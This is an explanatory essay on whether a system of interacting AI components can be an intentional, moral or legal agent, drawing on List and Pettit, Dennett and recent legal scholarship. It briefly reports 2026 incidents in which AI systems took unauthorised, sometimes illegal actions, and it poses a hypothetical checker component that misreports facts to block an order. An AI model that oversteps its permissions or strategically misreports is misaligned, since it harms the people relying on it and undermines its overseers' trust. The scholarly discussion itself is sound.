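# Whether a Complex System of Interacting AI Components Can Count as an Agent for Legal and Social Purposes

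## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A multi-component AI system is a set of AI models, tools, memories and ordinary programs that exchange information and work together on tasks. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a system can itself be an agent, distinct from its components and from the people and companies that build and run it. The answer matters for deciding who must honour the contracts the system makes and who is responsible for the harm it causes.

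Suppose a company that makes garden pumps has handed its purchasing to such a system. A planner, a large language model (a program trained on text that can follow and write instructions), turns sales forecasts into a list of things to buy. A market researcher searches suppliers' catalogues, and a negotiator writes to the suppliers and agrees terms. A checker compares each order with the company's budget, its contract rules and the import regulations. A payment component, an ordinary program with no AI in it, instructs the bank. All five read from and write to a shared memory, which is the sixth component. The work involves finance, law and logistics. The system also has many interaction points, meaning places where it exchanges information or takes action with people or other systems. These include the suppliers' inboxes, the warehouse staff's order screen and the bank's payment service.

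One Monday the company receives four thousand brass valves that nobody asked for and that don't fit any of its pumps. The market researcher had found a notice that a factory was closing a production line, and had recorded it in the shared memory as a coming valve shortage, so the planner added valves to the list. The negotiator got a good price for a large quantity, the checker confirmed that the price was within budget and the supplier was on the approved list, and the payment component sent a deposit. Every component did roughly what its builders meant it to do. No employee saw the order before the lorry arrived, and the supplier now wants the rest of its money.

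The valve example is invented, but systems built this way exist. Microsoft's Magentic-One has an "Orchestrator" model that manages four others, which handle web pages, files, code and a computer terminal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes a real case of odd purchasing, in which the AI company Anthropic put a model in charge of a small shop and it turned down good offers, fell for tricks about stocking tungsten cubes and sold goods at a loss.

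### Four questions about one order

Somebody who asks whether the purchasing system itself bought the valves may have any of four questions in mind.

- Is it an intentional agent, meaning something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both?
- Is it a moral agent, meaning one that can judge right and wrong and act on the judgement, and so can deserve blame?
- Is it a legal person, meaning anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties?
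- Does it have legal agency, meaning the capacity to create rights and duties through its own acts, as an adult does by signing a lease or denting a neighbour's car?

The answers can differ for the same individual, as they do for an infant. A one-year-old who crawls round a chair to reach a toy plausibly has a goal and some idea of where things are, but nobody blames her for what she breaks on the way. In many countries she can inherit a house, so she is a legal person, but a guardian has to sign if the house is sold. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls her a passive legal person, in contrast to an adult of sound mind, who runs her own affairs and is responsible for them. There is also disagreement about what passive personhood includes. Hiebaum (2025), in *Legal Personhood for Nonhuman and Future Entities*, holds that a child who owns property can owe the tax on it. Kurki holds that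 the duty is the guardian's, since nobody expects the infant to do anything about it.

People can also acquire legal agency in stages. Under the Finnish law on religious membership that Kurki describes, nobody can change a twelve-year-old's affiliation without her written consent, a fifteen-year-old can change it herself if her guardians agree, and an adult needs no one's permission. A proposal to give the purchasing system limited legal agency, perhaps up to a spending limit, would therefore be familiar in form.

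Every Western legal system treats corporations as legal persons, but philosophers still disagree about whether they are intentional agents, let alone moral ones. Scholars also disagree about whether corporations are legal agents. Hiebaum groups them with young children as entities that hold rights and duties but need a representative to act for them. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, uses Hiebaum's definition of legal agency but treats the corporation as the model of a non-human legal agent, because it owns property, makes contracts and sues in its own name.

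Most of this conflict is about what counts as a company's own act. A company can't physically sign a contract, so a director signs, and lawyers treat the signature as the company's. This is called attribution, which means treating an act or state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company. Whether companies have legal agency depends on whether attributed acts count as their own. Fourie's usage fits better with how people do business. The valve supplier thinks it has a contract with the pump company, whoever or whatever sent the email.

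Unlike the company, the purchasing system writes its own emails and moves money without a human signature, but it has no legal status. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes AI systems as "present in effect, absent as subjects of responsibility". Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that forbid legal personhood for AI.

There are also positions in between. American law before the Civil War classed slaves as property and denied them enforceable contracts, yet courts prosecuted them for crimes, so a legal system can impose duties while withholding most rights. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, reports a proposal to make AI systems "legal actors", which would have legal duties (to refuse an illegal order, for instance) without being legal persons. Whether this is coherent depends on how legal personhood is defined. For Hiebaum, the capacity to have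 a duty is enough for legal personhood, so these systems would be legal persons after all. Kurki thinks that legal persons hold a large bundle of rights and duties, so a system with one or two duties could fall well short.

None of the four questions is about whether something is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally for their own sake. An infant is a moral patient but not a moral agent. A company may be the reverse if those who blame companies are right, since few of them think bankruptcy hurts the company itself. Hiebaum argues that moral status is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood, and Kurki observes that legal writers on AI personhood mostly appeal to its usefulness to people, for example in settling who pays. A legislature could therefore let the supplier sue the purchasing system without first deciding whether anything can go well or badly for the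 system. AI developers do not always separate these questions. Fourie complains that Anthropic's report on two of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, discusses Claude only as a moral patient or moral agent, in a section on the model's welfare.

### What people mean by "agent"

Much of the trouble comes from the word "agent", which in its broad sense means a doer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the English word to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that could act on matter. Philosophers usually require more. According to the encyclopedia's *Agency*, the standard conception ties action to intention, though some philosophers think that beings incapable of intentional action can be agents too.

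In law, agency is a relationship between a principal and an agent. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, both must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A sales clerk is an agent in both the legal and the philosopher's sense, while a burglar has no principal and so is an agent only in the philosopher's sense.

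The word "agent" can mean an independent doer or, in law, a representative whose words can bind the principal. The difference mattered when an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives. The tribunal rejected this argument, which has some appeal if an agent is an independent doer but not if "agent" is used in the legal sense. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* also mixes the two senses. It introduces moral agency as the ability to make autonomous decisions, then discusses it through the law of principals and agents, which is about representation.

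Scholars disagree about whether software can be an agent in the legal sense. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites a comment in the Restatement that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent at common law. To reconcile the competing views, Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. Desai and Riedl are more sceptical. They point out that software cannot consent to a relationship, and that the rules that restrain human agents assume someone who fears losing pay or paying damages.

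Their own illustration of an agent's authority shows how awkwardly the concept fits a system of several components. A boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a courier at $150 over others at $100 and $75. That was probably within the assistant's authority, because a reasonable person in the same position could have believed that the boss would agree. The test depends on what the agent believed and whether that belief was reasonable. In the valve order, the purchasing system's shared memory held the mistaken entry, the planner acted on it and the checker let the order through. It is far from obvious which of the system's six components, if any, believed that the company wanted valves.

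The software industry uses "agent" even more loosely. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. OpenAI's definition, which Willison finds much too vague, is a system that can work independently on the user's behalf. This combines both older senses of the word, the doer who works independently and the representative who works on someone's behalf. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science. The broadest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat.

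Another of the seven allows an agent's architecture to contain several agents. A software vendor can therefore call the planner, the negotiator and the whole purchasing system agents in good faith. Doing so doesn't help answer any of the four questions, so "component" is the safer word for the parts.

### Where the purchasing system belongs among other agents

Fourie classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective), and its locus (whether the thing that has it is human or non-human). Fourie then grades the eight resulting combinations by how widely scholars accept them.

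| | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, legal | Conventional: an adult who signs contracts | Controversial: an animal or an AI system |
| Individual, moral | Conventional: an adult who answers for right and wrong | Controversial: an AI system |
| Collective, legal | Contested: joint authors liable for a libel | Conventional: a company or a state |
| Collective, moral | Contested: a nation that bears guilt for atrocities | Contested: a company that deserves moral blame |

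AI appears here only as an individual. That suits a single chatbot, but the purchasing system may belong lower down, with the collective agents. A collective agent is an intentional agent whose parts are, or could be, agents themselves. If the planner and the negotiator meet that description, and the whole system is also an intentional agent, then it belongs in the same column and rows as the pump company that owns it. The payment program and the memory need not rule this out, since companies also have parts that are not agents, such as filing cabinets. If none of the components could be an agent, the system is at most an individual with a complex internal structure.

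Moving the purchasing system down the table would achieve less than it seems to. The cell for collective, legal, non-human agency is conventional because legislatures in Canada, Australia, South Africa and elsewhere have passed statutes about companies, and no such statute covers the purchasing system. Fourie also counts as non-human everything except a human individual or a group of humans considered as such, which puts a company with ten thousand employees in the same column as a system with no human members. Anyone who argues from companies to AI systems has to show that the employees make no difference. Companies are an even weaker precedent for moral agency, because some philosophers deny that companies are moral agents, on the ground that a company's actions always originate in its members.

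Fourie thinks it unlikely that any present AI technology is a moral agent, but is more open to treating capable systems as legal agents, in addition to holding developers, owners and users responsible. This is because Fourie worries about responsibility gaps, where an AI system causes harm that a human would deserve blame for, but nobody is fully responsible. Fourie points to security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, in which AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions that nobody has ascribed to either company or to a particular developer.

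### The positions in dispute

There are four competing views on whether the purchasing system is an agent. Some philosophers think the right organisation is enough, so components that together represent the world and pursue goals can form an agent in its own right. Christian List and Philip Pettit have set out conditions of this kind for firms and states. Others think only prediction matters, so the system is an agent if the supplier can best predict its next offer by assuming that it seeks a low price. A third view is that agency comes in degrees and depends on the purpose of asking, so the system could be enough of an agent for contract law but not for blame. The fourth view is that no such system is an agent, however it is organised, because it lacks something that organisation cannot supply, such as a living body or a mind of its own.

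The legal dispute is partly independent of this one. Some people propose giving the system a legal identity, so that the supplier could bring a claim against the system itself. Others argue that courts should attribute everything the system does to people and companies. Gervais and Nay take this second position, though they accept that AI systems function as agents in practice. They would have courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to human principals through existing doctrines. In the case of the valves, the pump company would probably still face the supplier's claim.

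## The view that a well-organised system is an agent in its own right

Realists about group agency hold that an organisation can literally be an agent, distinct from all its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit, the best-known defenders of this view, developed it for firms, courts and states. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) extends it to machines. List holds that agency depends on how something works, not on its material, so it can exist in living tissue, electronics or a group of people. List suggests thinking of a company as an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips.

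### Three conditions for an intentional agent

For List, an intentional agent has three features: representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how the agent would like things to be; and the capacity to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it has all three. The definition includes no condition about consciousness or where the goals came from.

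In the purchasing system, the best candidate for a representational state is the entry in the shared memory about a valve shortage. The entry was about something outside the system, it could be wrong and in fact was, and it changed what the planner did next. The effect on the planner matters most, because a filing cabinet can also contain false statements about valves, but nothing in the cabinet acts on them.

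The system's goals are harder to identify. The company has instructed the planner to keep parts in stock, the negotiator to get low prices and the checker to enforce the rules. People wrote these instructions, but a new employee also gets most of her goals at work from other people. It is less clear whether separate instructions to separate components add up to a goal of the whole system. It would be good evidence that they do if the system worked around obstacles, so that when one supplier ran out, the market researcher found another and the negotiator started again. A system that passed a form from one component to the next and stopped at the first refusal would have a much weaker claim to a goal of its own.

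The purchasing system clearly meets the last condition, since it wrote to the supplier and sent a deposit. So it plausibly counts as an intentional agent on List's definition. That definition is not demanding, since many animals meet it and List thinks goal-directed behaviour is common in AI systems. It is more controversial to say that the whole system is an agent in addition to any component that is one. The planner has its own instructions and information, and might meet all three conditions without the rest of the system.

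### The argument from explanation

List argues that group agency is more than a figure of speech. His first premise is that we cannot explain what certain organised groups do without treating them as intentional agents. His second is that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it really has that property. So we have a provisional reason to believe these groups are agents.

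List supports the first premise by appealing to the social sciences. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. The second premise comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they can't explain certain phenomena without them. This kind of reason for believing in something is only provisional, because a better theory might do without it.

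Many groups fail this test. Treating the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as one agent does not help explain where they go. A strike is a harder case, since the workers coordinate and may share an intention, but List still holds that the agents are the individual workers. Joint action is not enough for group agency. A company whose board is feuding can still be an agent, without unanimity, as long as we need to treat it as one to explain what it does.

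AI systems can fail to qualify as agents in the same ways. If the purchasing systems of two rival pump makers order valves at the same time and push up the price, they resemble the pedestrians. A buying program and a selling program that meet once on an online marketplace are closer to the strikers. A single purchasing system is a better candidate for agency than either pair, because it has a lasting memory and fixed rules about what must happen before money leaves the account.

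### How rules turn members' acts into a company's decision

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that such rules make a corporation an agent. In Fourie's summary, a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules for making corporate decisions. The structure subordinates individual people's intentions and acts and combines them into a decision of the corporation.

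Suppose nine directors vote five to four to open a factory. One of the five wants jobs for her home town and another wants to annoy the chairman, but the reason recorded in the minutes is rising demand. Under the company's rules, the vote is the company's decision. It is correct to say both that five people voted for the factory for different reasons and that the company decided to open it.

The purchasing system has something similar. Its chart is the sequence in which components hand work to one another, and its rules include the spending limit and the requirement that the checker approve each order. When the payment component sent a short message instructing the bank, under these rules that message was also the system's payment for four thousand valves. No component had settled the whole purchase, since different components chose the item, handled the price and made the final check.

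French's account shows that we can describe the order as the system's act, but not that we have to. Critics such as Manuel Velasquez can still trace everything a corporation does to its members. List and Pettit turned to the logic of voting to show that the group-level description is needed.

### Three checkers and a contradiction

Suppose that after the valve affair the pump company replaces its one checker with three. Company policy is that a purchase is acceptable if and only if the supplier is authorised and the price is within the limit. All three checkers apply the policy correctly, but they read the paperwork differently.

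| | Supplier authorised? | Price within limit? | Accept the purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second checker | Yes | No | No |
| Third checker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three checkers accept each claim, but only the first accepts the purchase. If the system adopts the majority answer to every question, it will conclude that the supplier is authorised, that the price is within the limit and that the purchase is unacceptable. Together, these conclusions contradict company policy, although each checker's own answers are consistent with it. The contradiction arises because a different pair of checkers accepts each claim, and only the first checker is in both pairs.

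List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts with several judges. Two judges out of three may find that there was a valid contract, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while only one finds both and so holds the defendant liable. The defendant then wins if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the two premises and derive the verdict from the results. Likewise, whether the purchasing system places the order depends on whether it counts votes on the premises or on the conclusion.

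The questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. A purchasing system that keeps its past decisions in a shared memory would be in the same position.

### The impossibility theorem

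List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of at least two members that has to judge at least two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. It assumes that each member's judgements are complete (for every claim, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed, which means that the member accepts whatever follows from the claims already accepted. No rule for combining the members' judgements can guarantee group judgements that are also complete, consistent and deductively closed, if the rule is to meet these conditions:

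- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- Anonymity: the rule gives no member's judgements special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a claim depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The three checkers show why. Anonymity and systematicity require the system to give the same answer to claims with equally many supporters. Two checkers support each of the claims "the supplier is authorised", "the price is within the limit" and "these are not both true", so the system must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that the supplier is authorised and the price is within the limit, although it has rejected each of those claims.

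A group that wants coherent judgements therefore has to give something up. It can let one member decide, which violates anonymity, or it can require more than a simple majority, which leaves some questions open. With three linked questions, List and Pettit's formula requires more than two thirds. For three checkers that means unanimity, so the order in the table would get no answer at all. Majority voting gives coherent judgements if the members' views happen to line up along a single left-to-right scale, but no group can count on that.

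The remaining option is to vote on some claims first and derive the rest, which breaks systematicity. List and Pettit call this the premise-driven approach, and it can commit a group to something that no member accepts. In their example, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so the group decides to give up the pay rise. Anyone who predicted the decision from the employees' own views on the sacrifice would be wrong. This is the theorem's strongest support for List's first premise.

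The problem also affects numerical estimates. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of their other two estimates. The median estimates of 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers give a total of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of the total is 2,900 billion. A purchasing system could produce the same kind of inconsistency if it took the median of its components' estimates of unit price, quantity and total cost.

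### Whether the theorem applies to AI components

List concedes that no theorem of this kind separates an AI system's attitudes from those of the people who made it, and replies that none is needed. A company is made up of its members, and their attitudes, combined by its rules, determine its judgements. The theorem blocks the inference that the company's judgements are therefore nothing over and above theirs. An AI system's makers, by contrast, only cause it to exist and to work as it does. List compares them to parents, who help to shape their children but do not perform the grown children's actions. The reply is fair for a system that has spent months gathering information its makers never saw, but less convincing when the system is acting on an instruction that an employee typed in that morning.

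Components make up an AI system just as members make up a company. Dietrich and List note that judgement aggregation problems arise when someone combines the inputs of several AI agents, but they draw no conclusion about whether the combination is an agent. The following argument is therefore an inference from the theorem, not a claim by List, Pettit or Dietrich.

The theorem seems to apply, because its proof concerns sets of accepted claims and doesn't require the members to be human or conscious. If three checkers give yes-or-no answers to linked questions and a fixed rule combines the answers, the rule must violate one of the conditions. Language models sometimes contradict themselves, but List and Pettit point out that the result still holds if the rule must also handle inconsistent judgements.

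But this gives realists only limited support. The theorem matters only where several components judge the same claims. In the original purchasing system only the checker examined the price, so there were no votes to combine. The theorem also shows only that the system is distinct from its components, whereas the supplier's lawyers care about whether it is distinct from the pump company.

The bigger difficulty is that things that are obviously not agents can show the same mismatch. Suppose a sprinkler releases water when most of its three sensors report heat and most report smoke. If one sensor reports both, another only heat and the third only smoke, the water comes on even though only one sensor reported both. The theorem therefore defeats one argument against system-level agency, that the system's judgement on each question is just a tally of its components' judgements on that question,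 but it is not positive evidence that the system is an agent.

Whether a system counts as an agent in its own right also depends on how it reaches decisions. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most systems in which several language models solve a problem together use a majority vote, a judge or consensus. Majority voting can produce contradictory answers to linked questions. Using a judge means that the components' views don't count equally, and requiring consensus can leave questions unanswered because the models may never agree. Where a judge decides, the system's verdict is one component's verdict, so there is little reason to credit the system with a judgement of its own.

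In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) tested a system in which three specialist components examined a request from a field such as aviation or emergency management. One looked for breaches of policy, one for hidden harm and one for a need for higher approval. The specialists could revise their recommendations if they disagreed, and a fourth component then decided whether to comply, refuse or refer the request upwards. The study covered 2,400 cases on each of eight models. The fourth component often followed one specialist over the other two, but which one varied by model. Mistral-Small-24B followed a lone recommendation to refer upwards 69.8% of the time and a lone recommendation to comply 0.2% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B followed lone recommendations to comply 80.5% of the time.

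These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and all three specialists had instructions to look for risks, which probably made referrals more common. A realist can still say that counting the specialists' votes would not have predicted the decisions. However, someone who knew how the fourth component tended to behave could have predicted them without considering what the system as a whole believed.

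Systems without a judge may not support the realist's view any better. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that when language models discuss a question, the majority's final position tends to match the underlying model's direct answer, even if the participants start with different evidence and opinions. In one configuration the match scores were about 0.73 and 0.74. To the extent that a single model's answer predicts the group's, we don't need to ascribe beliefs to the group. The match is imperfect, and discussion can make the answer worse. In a set of cases where facts were at risk of being lost during discussion, the group's final judgement was wrong 19.2% of the time, even though the base model could answer correctly when given all the facts. This is a failure of the group, but lost messages are enough to explain it.

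A better case for the realist would be a system whose components come from different developers, have different information and vote on premises, but neither experiment tested such a system.

### Whether explanatory usefulness shows that something exists

List's argument depends on how far the explanatory value of treating a group as an agent supports the claim that it is one. Moen (2023) attacks the first premise with a principle of parsimony: we should attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. If the members' choices and the group's rules explain everything the group does, group agency is at best a useful fiction.

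In earlier work, Moen argued that members who vote strategically can lead a group to false beliefs, and that treating the group as an agent then doesn't help to explain or predict what it does. Suppose the system uses the premise-driven approach, and the second checker, which judges the price too high, aims to stop the order. It can do so by reporting that the supplier is not authorised, even though it judges from the paperwork that the supplier is. The system will then wrongly record that the supplier is not authorised. Someone who treated the system as an agent would look for the evidence that misled it and find none, because the error came from one checker's aim of stopping the order. Dietrich and List proved that, for linked questions of this kind, no rule can prevent such manipulation if it also produces consistent results from any combination of judgements and treats all members, and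 any two rival positions, evenly.

This objection is stronger against committees than against AI systems. An AI component that checks a decision need not have any stake in the outcome, whereas a director may care about it a great deal. Engineers can also hide the price from the component that judges the supplier, so that it has no basis for judging strategically. In this respect, a well-designed AI system could be a better group agent than a board of directors.

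The second premise raises a different problem. Usefulness alone doesn't show that something exists. Engineers calculate with frictionless surfaces and economists with average households of 2.4 people, though neither exists. List's premise sets a stricter test, which is whether explanations can do without the thing, but the answer depends on who is explaining. The supplier sees only emails, and may have no better explanation of them than that the system wants a low price. The company's engineer can open the shared memory, find the false entry and trace the order through the logs. If the test is what each of them needs, the system is an agent for the supplier and not for the engineer. Realists can't accept that, because they hold that agency is a fact about the system. The premise must therefore mean that even someone who knew everything about the components would miss something by leaving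 out the system's beliefs and goals.

Such a person could miss a pattern. Suppose the company swaps its planner for another developer's model and changes its catalogue provider, and the system still stocks up whenever its memory predicts a shortage. The engineer's logs explain each order separately, but "the system buys ahead when it expects shortages" explains what the orders have in common and predicts what will happen after the next swap. If the pattern disappeared every time a component changed, the system-level explanation would have nothing to explain. Engineers could test whether the pattern persists by swapping components in a real purchasing system, much more easily than economists could run the same test on a firm.

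A successful test would settle the question for the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that only prediction matters. For List, it would only be evidence that the system meets the three conditions. Here too, an AI system may be easier to study than a company, because an investigator can edit the entry about the valve shortage and see whether the orders change.

### What it would take to hold the system responsible

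An intentional agent is not necessarily one we can blame. List warns against arguing that a system must be responsible because nobody else is, since a hurricane may also do damage for which no human is to blame. An entity is fit to be held responsible only if it is a moral agent, has the information needed to judge its choices morally or reasonable access to that information, and has control over which option it takes. List adapts these conditions from a 2011 book with Pettit, which also states that the agent must face a morally significant choice.

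The valve order was mostly a financial blunder, but the purchasing system could easily face a morally significant choice, such as whether to buy the cheapest valves if they come from a factory with locked fire exits. The system could meet the information condition, since the market researcher can look up inspection reports and put them in the shared memory. It also has some control, because the checker can stop an order before the payment component acts. An employee's power to switch the system off doesn't remove this control, just as a manager's power to overrule a buyer doesn't excuse the buyer.

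Moral agency is the hard condition to meet. According to List, companies meet it through mechanisms such as compliance departments and ethics committees, which let them judge what is permissible and act accordingly. Outsiders can then challenge a company with moral reasons and expect reasons in return, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". List's test is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, even if it can do so only because its members are conversable. The purchasing system would not pass this test just because its language models can write a thoughtful paragraph about fire exits. If a campaigner emails the negotiator about the factory, the system must be able to stop the order in response.

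Adding components doesn't reliably make a system better at responding to moral reasons. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) draws on 1,980 runs in which groups of five language models discussed topics from citizens' assemblies. The models conducted their discussions about as well as humans do, but the discussions did little to improve intersubjective consistency, which is roughly whether participants who agree about the considerations also agree about what to do. The small gains were mostly on tractable questions, not ethically contested ones. Flechtner concludes that the evidence doesn't justify treating language models as autonomous deliberative agents. In the experiment by Sheshanarayana and Magar, a single component gave the same decision in 83.94% of scenarios whether or not the request came with pressure such as urgency or an appeal to authority. With three specialists and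 a judge, the figure fell to 72.63%. An agent that responds to moral reasons should be harder to sway than that, though a system could still rely on one capable component with the power to veto orders.

Present systems can therefore meet the information and control conditions within limits, while their moral agency remains in doubt. List wrote in 2021 that a big gap remained between intentional and moral agency in AI, but saw no reason in principle why engineers could not close it. They could program moral constraints into a system or train it on examples of good decisions. Programmed constraints make behaviour easier to verify but require someone to write morality down as rules, while training may capture human judgement better but is harder to check in advance.

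List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible, or if legal representatives take full responsibility for what it does. Assets, guarantees or insurance would cover fines and compensation. Where it is unrealistic to make a system a responsible agent, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm regardless of fault. List aims to prevent responsibility gaps and to stop companies from delegating risky decisions to a system and then claiming that nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

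A system that buys parts for garden pumps would probably not count as high-stakes, but a similar one that buys medicines for a hospital might. The hospital could then get permission to use it by accepting liability for its mistakes in advance. This would work even if the system were not an agent of any kind, so a regulator could adopt that half of List's proposal without accepting realism.

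## The view that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour

Suppose a supplier wants to predict how the purchasing system will respond to an offer of six thousand pump seals at 10% below the usual price. The supplier could try to calculate what every chip in the data centre will do. It could find out how the engineers designed the system and assume that each component will do its job. Or it could assume that the system wants cheap seals, believes what it has read in the supplier's emails, and will act sensibly. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls these strategies the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance.

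People switch between stances according to what works. Almost anyone can use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, the design stance fails and only physics helps. The intentional stance is most useful when the design is too complicated to follow. For example, people playing against a chess computer do best to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules.

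Taking the intentional stance means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett starts by crediting it with every relevant truth it has had the chance to learn. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually traces them to other beliefs, most of them true. For example, the purchasing system's false belief in a valve shortage grew out of a genuine notice about a factory.

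The intentional stance would still have failed to predict the valve order, because a sensible buyer doesn't stock up on parts that fit none of its pumps, however scarce they are. But Dennett requires prediction to be reliable, not perfect. He also accepts that when behaviour is muddled enough, there may be no fact about exactly what the agent believes. One bad order therefore doesn't disqualify the purchasing system as an agent, just as one silly purchase wouldn't disqualify a human shopper.

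### How Dennett differs from List

List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, whereas for Dennett, having beliefs just is being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. They could disagree about a machine that answered every email by looking it up in an enormous table of prewritten replies. If the intentional stance predicted its replies as well as it predicts a good buyer's, the machine would be an agent by Dennett's criterion. List could say that the evidence was misleading, because nothing in the machine worked as a belief or a goal.

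Dennett argues that in practice his criterion severely limits what a system can be like inside. A simple thermostat could equally well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are barely about temperature. If engineers gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would be hard to move to another job without changing how it works inside. The purchasing system also has many links to its surroundings, through suppliers' catalogues, stock levels and the bank.

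Dennett's view is attractive partly because outsiders can apply it. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen extends it to companies in *Groups as Agents*, and points out that people ascribe beliefs to others without knowing how they work inside. The valve supplier could likewise use only the purchasing system's emails and payments to decide whether it is an agent.

### Predictions that come too easily

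An obvious objection is that this view counts almost anything as an agent. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, and that attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance often gives predictions that nobody could practically get any other way.

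*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact reply, defining agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

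The main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way. If the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, the mouse gets it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% of the time by choosing left. If the cheese is then moved so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that learns of the change will start choosing left, and this adaptation makes it an agent.

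On its own, a thermostat fails the test. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. The same reasoning could apply to the purchasing system. Suppose a supplier starts charging for returns. If the system orders more cautiously when it learns of the charge, it passes the test on its own. If its ordering doesn't change until an engineer rewrites the planner's instructions, the adaptation belongs to the system and the engineer together.

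### Agents in causal games

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this approach to groups. It uses causal games, which are diagrams of causes and effects in which some variables are decisions. In the mouse's game, the mouse's choice affects where it ends up, which affects whether it gets the cheese. All three are object variables, which describe what happens on one occasion.

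Each object variable has a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variables here are how slippery the ice is, how often the cheese is on each side, and the mouse's policy, meaning its rule for choosing. Mechanism variables can affect one another, as when moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy. The definition of an agent then needs three further ideas:

- A context for a policy is a setting of all the other mechanism variables.
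- A utility function gives a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes.
- A rationality relation specifies, for each context, which policies a rational agent with a given utility function could adopt.

Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best-response rationality, which allows only the policies with the highest expected utility in the context. In symbols, a policy s is a best response in context c if E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c] for every alternative policy s′. A mechanism variable is an agent relative to a rationality relation and a utility function if it takes an allowed policy in every context. The mouse is an agent relative to best-response rationality and a utility function that assigns 1 to getting cheese and 0 to getting none.

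The lectern problem also has a mathematical form. If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every policy is a best response, so every mechanism variable is an agent relative to it. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that such a model makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently, given the same inputs, in at least two contexts. This definition includes the mouse but excludes the lectern and the rock.

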